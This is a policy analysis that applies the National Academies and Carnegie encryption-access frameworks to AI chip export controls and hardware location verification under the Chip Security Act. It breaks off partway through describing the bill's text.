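# Testing AI chip and model controls with the evaluation questions from the encryption debate

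## Background: government access to encrypted data and controls built into AI chips

Exceptional access is a built-in way for a government to read data that encryption would otherwise keep from it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Engineers, police forces and civil-liberties groups have argued over exceptional access since the early 1990s. The argument over AI chips grew largely out of the restrictions the United States placed on advanced chip exports in October 2022. Two US expert groups, a National Academies committee in 2018 and a Carnegie Endowment working group in 2019, wrote questions for judging exceptional-access proposals. Whether those questions also suit AI chips depends on how similar the two kinds of control are.

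### Encryption and the dispute over access

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into a scrambled form that only someone with the right key can unscramble. The key is, in practice, a long number, and the protection depends on keeping it secret.

For a long time, the company that stored a file or carried a message could usually read it, so investigators took a court order to the company. This doesn't work when only the user holds the key. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) describes how such encryption became normal. Thieves were using data from lost devices to commit fraud, state laws spared companies from some duties if the lost data had been encrypted, and vendors wanted to distance themselves from the government after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Many products now encrypt data by default.

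In the early 1990s, US agencies foresaw that encryption could block their access to data, and they pressed for key escrow, in which a copy of a decryption key is kept so that an authorised third party can use it. The Clipper chip was the best-known design. The government dropped the idea after a long debate. The demand for access returned in 2014, when the FBI director, James Comey, said that investigators were "going dark", meaning that they had legal authority to read communications but often lacked the technical ability.

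Supporters of government access argue that a company's design decision can block a search that a judge has authorised with a warrant after examining the evidence, in murder and terrorism cases as much as in trivial ones. They say investigators lose more evidence each year because more of it exists only in digital form, and officials say that alternative sources are limited.

Critics reply that nobody can build a means of access that only the police can use. Any access system adds code, keys and staff that thieves and foreign intelligence services can attack, and it puts everyone's devices at risk, though nearly all of their owners are not under investigation. Serious criminals can also switch to products that do not comply. In 2015, a group of cryptographers and security experts, many of whom had studied the same question in 1997, concluded that mandated access would do more damage than it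 would have twenty years earlier. Some former intelligence chiefs also doubted that such access was needed. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, observed that the agency was collecting more than ever even though it had lost the encryption fight of the 1990s.

The National Academies committee accepted the central point of each side, that adding exceptional access necessarily weakens security and that leaving it out necessarily hampers investigations, each to some degree. The size of both effects remains in dispute, and the committee found little data on either.

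### The San Bernardino iPhone

The best-known test came after an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people on December 2, 2015. The next day, the FBI seized an iPhone used by one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the phone had a numeric passcode, a delay after wrong guesses, and a function that could erase the data after ten failures. Without the delay and the erase function, a computer could have run through the possible passcodes quickly.

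On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order requiring Apple to help by providing a version of the phone's operating system without the protections against guessing the passcode. The FBI could not use a version it wrote itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The government was therefore asking the manufacturer to use its control over the device's software against the device's user, rather than asking for a stored key as it had in the 1990s.

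Comey presented the request as narrow. He said the FBI wanted only a chance, with a warrant, to guess one passcode, and did not want a master key (Fortune, 2016). He also told a House committee that the code would work only on that phone (Levine, *Idea That Apple's Help Could Endanger Others' Phones*, 2016). Apple argued in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the technique, once it existed, could open any number of devices, and that if a court could order this, it could later order the company to build surveillance software.

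These claims conflict less than they seem to. The order required Apple to tie the software to one phone's identifier, so the finished file would have been of little use on other phones. Apple's stronger argument was about the orders that could follow. The Intercept's *FBI Director Admits Apple Case Could Be a Game Changer* (2016) reported that Comey had conceded that the ruling could "be instructive for other courts".

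No court settled the dispute. An outside vendor demonstrated a way into the phone on March 20, and on March 28 the government told the court that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018). Critics of mandates can point out that the FBI got in without one. Supporters can answer that it took almost four months, in a case with the highest priority, and depended on a vendor who happened to be close to a solution. The inspector general found that the vendor had almost 90 percent of a solution before the FBI unit that worked with it began looking for help.

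### AI chips and the reasons for restricting them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together in a data centre. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that this makes chips the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to control. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count and withhold, and very few companies can make them, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. Heim and colleagues also warn that an authoritarian government or an abusive regulator could exploit control over computing power.

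The United States controls access to AI chips mainly through export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the bureau's stated concern that advanced models could help a rival state develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage. The rules have changed often. The government tightened them in 2023, then in December 2025 announced plans to approve sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China, as McGuire describes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In November 2026 the bureau added a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that exported chips end up in a place or with a user that the rules forbid. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt.

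Chips can be diverted because sellers and regulators usually lose track of them after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export. In one case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to show inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

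### How many chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The interview doesn't name the source, which is probably *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's central estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI also measures them in units of one Nvidia H100's computing power. Its median estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

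Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts the total down for allegations that may be false and up for schemes that nobody has caught. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

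The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but both use some of the same smuggling cases. The weakest number is the share of diversion that is discovered. Epoch AI puts it at about 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The implied total is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent.

A few large cases also account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The list covers about 157,000 chips, and 50,000 of those belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia could not find in an audit. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went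 to China. But Grunewald also relays newer allegations that shipments took about 240,000 banned chips into China, though it is unclear how far they overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as likely evidence of smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) says that diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown, which seems right. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would supply several training runs of the size that Heim and colleagues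 describe.

### How a chip proves its identity

Most proposals for finding or controlling these chips need a way for someone far away to know which chip is answering. The standard tool is a digital signature, which uses a pair of linked keys. The private key produces a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but cannot feasibly forge one. A typical design works as follows:

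1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, built-in code checks that the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip itself, carries the maker's signature. The chip also computes a short fingerprint of that firmware.
3. The verifier, the party that wants to check a claim about the chip, sends it a fresh random number.
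4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprint and returns the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The reply is an attestation, which is a signed statement from a chip that proves its identity or state to someone at a distance. Nvidia already sells remote attestation to customers who want assurance that nobody has tampered with their computing, and Google uses a similar system to check chips in its own data centres.

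By itself, an attestation shows only that something holding the chip's private key answered, not where the chip is or who owns it. Someone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip from anywhere. CNAS cautions that commercial security features generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a smuggler's customer has. Whoever holds the firmware signing key can also change what the chip does after the sale, which gives the maker lasting power over it, as Apple had over Farook's iPhone.

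### Reporting, restricting and exposing

CNAS lists chip mechanisms alongside the policy goals they might serve. For a comparison with encryption, it is more useful to sort the mechanisms by what the outside party gains from each.

Some mechanisms report a fact. In a location check, a chip returns a signed reply to a server, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Others restrict use. An operating licence makes a chip slow down or stop when a signed permission runs out, and a bandwidth cap keeps buyers from linking many chips into one large training cluster. A third kind would expose content, letting an outsider read what the chip is processing, such as a company's model, its training data or its users' messages. Clipper was of this third kind, as is every form of exceptional access.

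These categories overlap somewhat. A report on how hard a chip is working also reveals something about the work, since power readings can show when a company is training a model. A firmware update could also turn a chip that reports on its use into one that restricts it. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI wanted Apple to lift a restriction, the limit on passcode guesses, to expose the contents of a phone.

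People compare the two fields because both add a capability for an outside party to a device that someone else owns. CNAS, which favours chip mechanisms, cites Clipper as the example of a bad one. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a US bill that would require location checks, rejects the comparison, arguing that these checks read no data. The owners also differ. Default encryption protects hundreds of millions of ordinary people, while AI chips sit mostly in data centres, and the holder of a smuggled chip may be the party the control targets.

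The comparison between exceptional access and chip controls therefore needs to be tested on particular designs. If the problems with exceptional access came from letting an outsider read content, a mechanism that only reports a chip's location should avoid most of them. If they came from giving an outsider any access to the device, a location check shares them to some degree, and an off-switch shares them to a greater degree.

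## What the National Academies and Carnegie frameworks ask

Both expert groups wrote their questions to evaluate proposals that would let an outsider read encrypted content, and both wanted debate about particular designs rather than encryption in general. The National Academies committee covered all kinds of encrypted data. The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) deals mainly with locked phones and sets stricter tests for them.

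### The National Academies committee

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, chaired the committee. Its fourteen members included cryptographers, national-security lawyers, a Tennessee state investigator and employees of Microsoft, Intel and Google. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations and the National Science Foundation paid for the study. The study's terms called for an analysis of options and trade-offs but excluded the question of whether the government should require access at all.

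The committee developed and tested its questions using three designs that computer scientists had presented to it, but it did not judge specific designs. The questions apply to any "approach", which can be a legal duty on manufacturers, a policy choice such as more funding for agencies' own efforts, or a particular technology. The committee hoped the questions would help people improve a proposal as well as judge it. It expected every approach to be only partly effective, so it did not think a flaw necessarily ruled one out. One author told KERA News (2018) that "the details really matter", and the committee worried more about vague proposals than flawed ones because some of the questions cannot be answered for a vague proposal.

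The eight questions, with their main sub-questions, are:

- Q1, effectiveness: Does the approach work at all? What scale, speed and reliability does the objective call for, and does the approach reach them? How long will it keep working as technology changes?
- Q2, security: How does the approach change the security of the device or data it opens, and of computer systems generally? Could outsiders exploit it? If someone steals the credentials, can anyone detect the theft and cancel them, and how much abuse could follow?
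- Q3, rights: For people under investigation, does the approach allow access only with proper authority, and only to the content that the authority covers? For everyone else, how likely is accidental or deliberate surveillance, and how much would agencies collect about people who merely talk to a target? Would even lawful use become so common that it deterred people from speaking or associating freely?
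- Q4, commerce: Can US companies still sell their products abroad as secure? Can researchers and companies still improve encryption and bring out new products?
- Q5, cost: How much will design, testing, compliance, enforcement and oversight cost, counting the customers who leave and the products that nobody launches? Who pays?
- Q6, law: Does the approach comply with the Constitution, and does it fit with other laws and government aims, such as support for democracy movements abroad? Does it depend on unsettled law, such as whether the Fifth Amendment lets a court demand a suspect's passcode?
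- Q7, international effects: What would the approach do to trade, to international agreements and to foreign users whom no US agency is investigating? Would people escape it by switching to foreign or home-made products, and what would border officers do about travellers' non-compliant devices?
- Q8, oversight: Can auditors detect misuse, unintended harm from authorised use, and a decline in effectiveness over time?

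The answer to Q1 depends heavily on the objective. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million to get into the San Bernardino phone. The committee thought a slow and expensive method could be entirely appropriate for a single phone, but an agency that wants the contents of many phones needs a far cheaper one. An evaluator also has to consider the staff and premises that handle requests, the checks on who is asking, and how easily a user can add a second layer of encryption.

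Within Q2, the committee considered the effect on security generally harder to assess, and more important, than the effect on one type of device. A legal limit on the strength of encryption would endanger everybody's phone, while police who trick a suspect into revealing a passcode endanger only one. The committee also wanted evaluators to assume that governments can lose secrets, and cited the software flaws, reportedly stolen from the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, that became public in 2016 and 2017.

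### How many phones a vendor would unlock

Effectiveness and security can conflict, as the National Academies committee's discussion of phone unlocking shows. The committee thought it reasonable to guess that if the law required each phone maker to open locked phones for the police, there would be tens of thousands of requests a year. Each maker would receive thousands to tens of thousands, depending on its market share. The committee inferred this rough estimate from the number of criminal wiretaps and from the locked phones that just two offices, the FBI and the Manhattan District Attorney's, had reported. The estimate excludes requests from foreign governments.

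Supporters of an unlocking duty argue that vendors could protect an unlocking key the same way they protect the keys that sign software updates. But vendors rarely use update keys, and only a few trusted employees handle them. A vendor might need its unlocking key several times a day and might have to authorise more employees to use it, which raises the risk from a dishonest insider. The unlocking key is also more useful to a thief, who could use it immediately to open a phone in their possession. A thief with an update key must still write malicious software that works on the target, which takes considerable skill.

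A vendor that hires more people to answer police faster therefore does better on Q1 and probably worse on Q2. The committee noted that supporters and critics disagree about how much worse.

### A trade-off without measurements

All eight questions begin with "to what extent", but the committee admitted that nobody can precisely measure either side of what it called the fundamental trade-off between security and investigations.

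A security failure in the access feature may be unlikely, but it could affect every user of the product. Engineers are poor at measuring how secure any computer system is, so they cannot say very precisely how much one added feature weakens it.

Police data is not much better. The FBI and some local offices count the phones they cannot open, but the counts are incomplete and do not measure how often a case failed because investigators could not get what was on the phone. Some investigations with locked phones only take longer, and others succeed with different evidence. Most of the missing data is at the state and local level, where no system exists to collect it.

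Both sides also depend on guesses about behaviour. The committee could say only that the share of criminals who would switch to non-compliant encryption is more than 0 percent and, because most people keep a product's default settings, less than 100 percent. It gave the same answer about the share of foreign companies that would stop buying US products. This is honest but leaves almost the whole range open, and a rule that 10 percent of criminals evade is very different from one that 90 percent evade.

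Evaluators can still often use the questions to tell which of two designs is safer, even when nobody knows how safe either one is. For example, a key that works only for someone holding the phone exposes fewer people than one that works over the internet. But evaluators cannot use the questions to establish that a design's benefits exceed its harms, because that requires knowing how large the effects are, and the committee could supply only their direction.

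### Carnegie's narrowing to one kind of access

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University convened their working group in 2018. It included former senior officials of the FBI, CIA and NSA, civil-rights advocates, and computer scientists. The cryptography policy scholar Susan Landau served on both this group and the National Academies committee, and several other members of the Carnegie group had reviewed the committee's draft, so the two frameworks are not independent. The Carnegie group said it wanted to expand on the earlier study rather than repeat it.

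Its main criticism of the public debate was that people argued about all encryption at once. The group therefore made six choices, each of which set part of the problem aside:

1. Domestic law enforcement rather than foreign intelligence. Intelligence agencies may have options abroad that the police lack.
2. Data at rest, meaning stored data, rather than data in motion, such as messages travelling between phones.
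3. Mobile phones rather than other computers or cloud storage. Police ask about phones most often, owners can reconfigure a laptop more freely, and cloud providers often hold the keys already.
4. Key escrow rather than a special software update for the target's phone. If people suspect that updates may carry police software, they may stop installing them and leave their phones open to hackers.
5. A key held on the phone rather than in a central store. A thief who broke into a central store could expose many or even all users at once.
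6. A key that someone can retrieve only with the phone in hand. If remote retrieval were possible, an attacker could automate it, and the keys would be no safer than in a central store.

The remaining case is quite narrow. In the group's example, the FBI arrests a suspected money launderer whose phone will erase itself if anyone tries to guess the password. Agents obtain a warrant and then extract from the phone a key that opens only that phone. The group did not conclude that any existing proposal achieves this safely, or that any future one will. It chose this case because it thought that if people could not have a constructive discussion about it, they probably could not have one about any other case.

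For data in motion, however, the group could identify no approach that balanced the competing concerns reasonably well, and it advised governments not to pursue access, at least for now. This is the firmest verdict in either framework, and former FBI officials put their names to it even though the police cite encrypted messages as one of their major problems. Modern messaging protocols encrypt each message with its own temporary session key, so that the secrecy of one message does not depend on the others, a property called forward secrecy. To give the police access, a company would have to record the session keys, store them after use or link them to other keys. Any of these would break forward secrecy, weaken everyone's messages and create an enormous target for criminals and foreign intelligence services.

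The members accepted that developers can build encryption that lets an authorised third party in, since some companies already use disk encryption that their own IT staff can open. They also accepted that the police can function while encryption becomes more widespread. But they reported "significant disagreement" on the central questions of whether the law should require developers to provide access and whether the police should simply have to cope with every kind of encryption. They also disagreed about software updates. Some thought a targeted update could be a narrow and lawful method, and objected that nobody had yet produced evidence that consumers would start refusing updates.

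### Eight principles and nine use cases

The Carnegie group began with a list of principles by the computer scientist Stefan Savage, which it called good but incomplete, and added tests of benefit, equity and targeting. It said that proposals should meet all eight of the resulting principles at a minimum:

- Utility: The proposal meaningfully and predictably helps with a real law-enforcement problem that someone has demonstrated.
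- Equity: It has meaningful safeguards against worsening existing disparities in policing, such as those by race or class.
- Specificity: The means of opening one phone is useful only for that phone. No master key exists, and nobody could practically turn the system to mass surveillance even after breaking part of it.
- Focus: It does not appreciably reduce security for the public, only for people whose phones the police lawfully open.
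- Authorization: The police can use it only after proper legal process, such as obtaining a warrant.
- Limitation: The legal standards for that process restrict its use, for example to serious enough crimes and to particular searches.
- Auditability: Each use leaves a record for overseers, and the phone's user eventually learns of it.
- Transparency, evaluation and oversight: The authorities document their use of the system and report it publicly in enough detail for policymakers and the public to hold them to account.

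The National Academies questions address most of the same issues as the Carnegie principles, but in a different form. For example, a proposal can do more or less well on Q2, whereas a proposal with a master key fails Carnegie's specificity principle outright. The National Academies framework also has a separate question about cost, while Carnegie has no principle for it.

The group then proposed that evaluators test each design against nine scenarios, which it called use cases.

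| Use case | Scenario | What evaluators should find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International border | Foreign officers confiscate a traveller's phone and try to read it without the traveller's help | Could they exploit the access method on this phone, or on many? |
| 2. Remote access | Skilled, well-funded hackers look for a way into phones on a massive scale | Does any one access point lead to many phones, and how likely are the hackers to succeed? |
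| 3. Individual misuse | Someone holding another person's phone, perhaps in a marriage dispute, tries to read it | What prevents this, and would success expose one phone or many? |
| 4. Disabling by a suspect | A suspect facing arrest tries to block police access | How hard is this, and would the suspects who matter most learn to do it? |
| 5. Supply chain | A hostile government plants altered hardware or software in phones | Which parts would it need to alter, and could it defeat protections on a large scale? |
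| 6. Insider threat | Someone at the phone maker, the service provider or a police agency subverts the system | Could the insider open one phone or a great many, or hand that ability to a foreign state? |
| 7. Local policing | The method spreads from the FBI to local police | Can local agencies secure and audit it, and would it worsen racial inequities? |
| 8. Technology competition | US law requires the system in phones | Would US companies lose sales or face contradictory laws? |
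| 9. Human and civil rights | A repressive regime seeks data without legitimate legal process | What protects someone like a human rights activist? |

For every scenario, the group asked whether someone could compromise an individual phone and how many phones they could compromise. It also asked for a comparison with the status quo under reasonable assumptions about engineering and user behaviour. The number of phones matters because any access method will occasionally fail. If each failure exposes one phone, a society might tolerate a few failures in return for solved crimes, but a single failure that exposes every phone could outweigh decades of successful use.

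### The questions applied to the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, is a useful trial of both frameworks because its design is on record and its fate is known. It encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm called Skipjack. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, against 56 bits for the government's existing standard, so an eavesdropper trying every key faced about 17 million times as many possibilities. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the police would have listened in:

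1. The factory gave each chip a permanent secret "unit key". The government split a copy into two parts, and offices in the Commerce and Treasury departments each kept one part.
2. For every call, the chip sent an extra block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the key to that call, encrypted with the unit key, and the chip's serial number.
3. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that was the same in every chip.
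4. Police who were tapping the line used the family key to read the serial number, then took that number and a court order to the two offices.
5. The two parts together formed the unit key, which unlocked the key to the call. The police could then hear both sides of the conversation.

Neither group published an assessment of Clipper, so the answers that follow are an application of their questions and not their findings.

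Whether escrow made phones more secure (Q2) depends on the comparison. The National Research Council pointed out that almost all calls at the time had no encryption, so an escrowed phone was safer than an ordinary one, though less safe than a phone with equally strong encryption and no escrow. The two-part key was a safeguard because a corrupt official in one department could not decrypt anything alone. The weak point was revocation, because nobody could change a unit key during the life of the chip. The key opened every call to and from that phone, so anyone who kept a copy after a lawful wiretap could keep using it.

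Carnegie's question of whether a breach would expose one phone or many also gives a mixed result for Clipper. One leaked unit key exposed one phone, but a thief who copied both departments' key stores could have listened to every Clipper phone in the country. The Carnegie group would have set Clipper aside well before reaching this question, because Clipper gave access to data in motion, kept its keys in central stores and did not require the police to have the phone.

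Technical oversight (Q8) was poor because the algorithm was secret. A few outside experts with security clearances examined it and found no shortcut for breaking it, but they had limited time and resources, and nobody else could check their work.

Clipper did worst on effectiveness (Q1). The police depended entirely on the access field, so a user who could make it useless would keep the strong encryption and escape the wiretap. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examined this field. The National Academies committee later cited the paper when it stated that researchers had found several weaknesses that could interfere with government access, but none that would let outsiders decrypt the calls.

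Even without these flaws, criminals had no need to buy a Clipper phone, because the scheme was voluntary, including for federal agencies. By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure telephone devices in four versions, only two of which contained Clipper. US government customers bought most of the units that relied on Clipper alone, and AT&T did not feature the chip in its sales literature. Phones with key escrow found few buyers in the United States and even fewer abroad, where customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. These products disappeared from the market once the government stopped promoting key escrow for communications.

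Key escrow did better where it helped the owner. The committee noted in 2018 that Microsoft's disk encryption stored a recovery key by default and that Apple offered an equivalent on Macs, because people who forget their passwords can lose their files. Clipper encrypted phone calls, which hardly anyone needs to recover later, so it exposed buyers to a risk with no matching benefit. Evaluators could miss this if Q4 covered only US competitiveness.

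### The 1996 advice to test first

According to the 2018 committee, the National Research Council's 1996 report recommended that the government test any escrow scheme at scale before requiring its use, and nobody has ever done this for escrowed communications. The original wording is slightly different. The report recommended that the government explore escrowed encryption for its own uses and work with other nations on it, but not promote it aggressively until there was experience to draw on.

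The 1996 committee gave four reasons. Nobody knew how to run escrow on a large scale, especially across borders. The people with the most to hide would have the strongest motive to get around it, and doing so was technically easy. Communications technology was changing quickly, and imposing a solution to a need that might never arise could distort its development. Most important, in the committee's view, nobody knew how customers would respond.

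The 1996 study advised learning more about escrow rather than rejecting it. New America's *National Academies Report on Encryption Should Pave the Way* (2018), a press release from a Washington think tank, describes the study as finding that the dangers of any access method would far outweigh the benefits. That is stronger than the study's recommendation, which allowed the government to promote escrow later if encrypted communications became a significant problem for the police. There is still a good case for a trial, because running a system at realistic volume would replace some of the guesses in Q1, Q2 and Q5 with measurements. It would reveal less about rare catastrophic failures, which might not occur during a trial of a few years.

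### Questions without weights or verdicts

Within a day of the 2018 report's release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had given evidence to the committee, called its framing "hopelessly slanted". EFF objected that the committee had merged the questions of whether to require access and how to provide it. All the report's options, including passing no new law, take meeting the government's need for plaintext as the goal and treat everything else as a drawback. EFF also counted only three pages on civil liberties out of nearly a hundred, and wanted a fuller answer on how Apple could refuse to wiretap a user for China while wiretapping one for the FBI.

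EFF's criticism is partly fair. Q1, the first question, is only about whether the police would get the access their supporters want, and no question covers how much good default encryption does. But Q2, Q3 and Q7 cover most of the harms that EFF lists, and an evaluator who took them seriously could easily reject a proposal.

In FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018), Cate replied to the broader complaint that the report had reached no conclusion. The study's funders had ruled out specific recommendations, which he said was frustrating at first. He came to see this as an advantage, because the opposing sides in this debate can rarely agree on facts or even vocabulary, and the committee's very different members had agreed on both. His reply explains why the report has no verdict, but a policymaker who has answered all eight questions must still decide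 how much loss of privacy to accept in order to solve a murder. Robyn Greene of New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the questions and thought the only appropriate answer was that no policy should weaken encryption or limit access to it, a position the committee itself did not endorse.

Carnegie's principles are closer to a pass-fail test, because a proposal must meet all of them. But they depend on words such as "meaningful" and "appreciably", which the group didn't define with numbers, and members who disagreed about whether to require access could all sign them.

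A few months after the report came out, *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) applied the committee's questions to a system proposed by Ray Ozzie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Two of the five cryptographers who wrote the paper had sat on the committee. Under Ozzie's design, a phone stores its decryption key in a form only the vendor can unlock. Police with a court order extract this locked key and send it to the vendor, which returns the usable version. The phone then opens and permanently stops accepting changes, which preserves the evidence but also ruins the phone.

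The analysis found definite problems under several questions. An owner could defeat the system by installing an app that encrypts data a second time (Q1). Anyone who stole the vendor's key could open any of that vendor's phones they had in hand, and criminals could trick the police into requesting the key to someone else's phone (Q2). The police would probably have to pay several hundred dollars to replace each phone they opened (Q5). Other countries would almost certainly demand the same access, and many would want unlocking centres on their own territory (Q7). On many other points, including most of Q3, the proposal lacked the necessary detail.

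Ozzie's design is also a hard case for Carnegie's narrowing, although neither group assessed it in this way. It satisfies all six choices, since the escrowed key sits on the phone and the police need the phone to get it. But the design still has a central secret, held by the vendor. The vendor's key works on every phone the vendor makes, which looks very much like the master key that the specificity principle forbids.

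Bellovin and colleagues wrote that the answer to most of the framework's questions was "It is impossible to determine", but still concluded that it would be foolish to legislate on the basis of Ozzie's design. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on a rule that isn't in the framework: the people who propose an access system must show it is safe before anyone requires it. A police chief who thought the makers of encrypted phones should carry the burden of proof could accept all of Bellovin and colleagues' answers and ask Congress to pay for a more detailed design.

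## Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden country. The best-known method is ping-based location verification, a timed check that shows roughly where a chip is without reading its data. Neither the National Academies committee nor the Carnegie group has assessed location checks, so the judgements below are this report's own, based on their questions.

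### How a timed reply limits distance

The check adds a clock to an ordinary attestation:

1. A trusted organisation sets up "landmark" servers at known sites in data centres around the world.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. When the signed reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

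Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in fibre-optic cable. If a reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal took on average 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 km if the whole route was ordinary fibre, or 750 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio links are nearly that fast, so a verifier that distrusts the chip's owner should use the larger figure. The true distance is usually well below both figures, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

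Suppose a Malaysian company bought the chip and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light takes more than 17 milliseconds to travel there and back, so a 5-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen. It does not show that the chip is in the right building, or even in Malaysia, because the chip could be anywhere within 750 km of Singapore, which includes much of Sumatra.

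The owner of a chip can easily delay the reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so extra delay only widens the circle. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network may look as if it could be in China, but a chip in China cannot look as if it must be in Malaysia. A relay computer beside the landmark doesn't help a smuggler either, because the real chip still has to sign the random number and the messages still have to travel the whole way. The landmark can reduce the effect of congestion, which varies from moment to moment, by repeating the exchange and keeping the fastest reply. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that if the circle is still very wide, the width is itself a reason for suspicion.

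Satellite positioning would be more precise than measuring delays, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To show that a chip is within 20 miles, a landmark has to be very close to it and receive a reply in roughly a fifth of a millisecond. Checks in Singapore don't need that precision, but Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a check there needs a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip is still in Vietnam.

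### Copied keys and chip fingerprints

The timing measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If someone copies the key out of a chip, a machine near the landmark can answer quickly and correctly while the chip itself runs in another country. The landmark would then accurately calculate the distance to that machine rather than to the chip.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its hardware instead of by a stored key. No two chips are physically identical, and the small differences between them can serve as a fingerprint that nobody can copy as a file. In small-scale tests in 2026, their method re-identified GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) with up to 100 percent accuracy.

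This is a proof of concept, and "up to" marks the best result. An export scheme would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even after years of heat and wear. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, which a small test could easily miss, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify 100 of them. The fingerprint also has to be part of the timed reply. Otherwise the check would show that the genuine chip exists somewhere and that some device answered quickly from nearby, but not that they are the same device.

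### The bill's progress and text

According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the companion bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Lawmakers then wanted to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

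Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so this section describes the provisions in the June 28 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The final wording may differ.

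The requirement has become looser over time. In August 2025, the wording before the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The June 2026 text calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. It lets the Commerce Department accept any of four methods:

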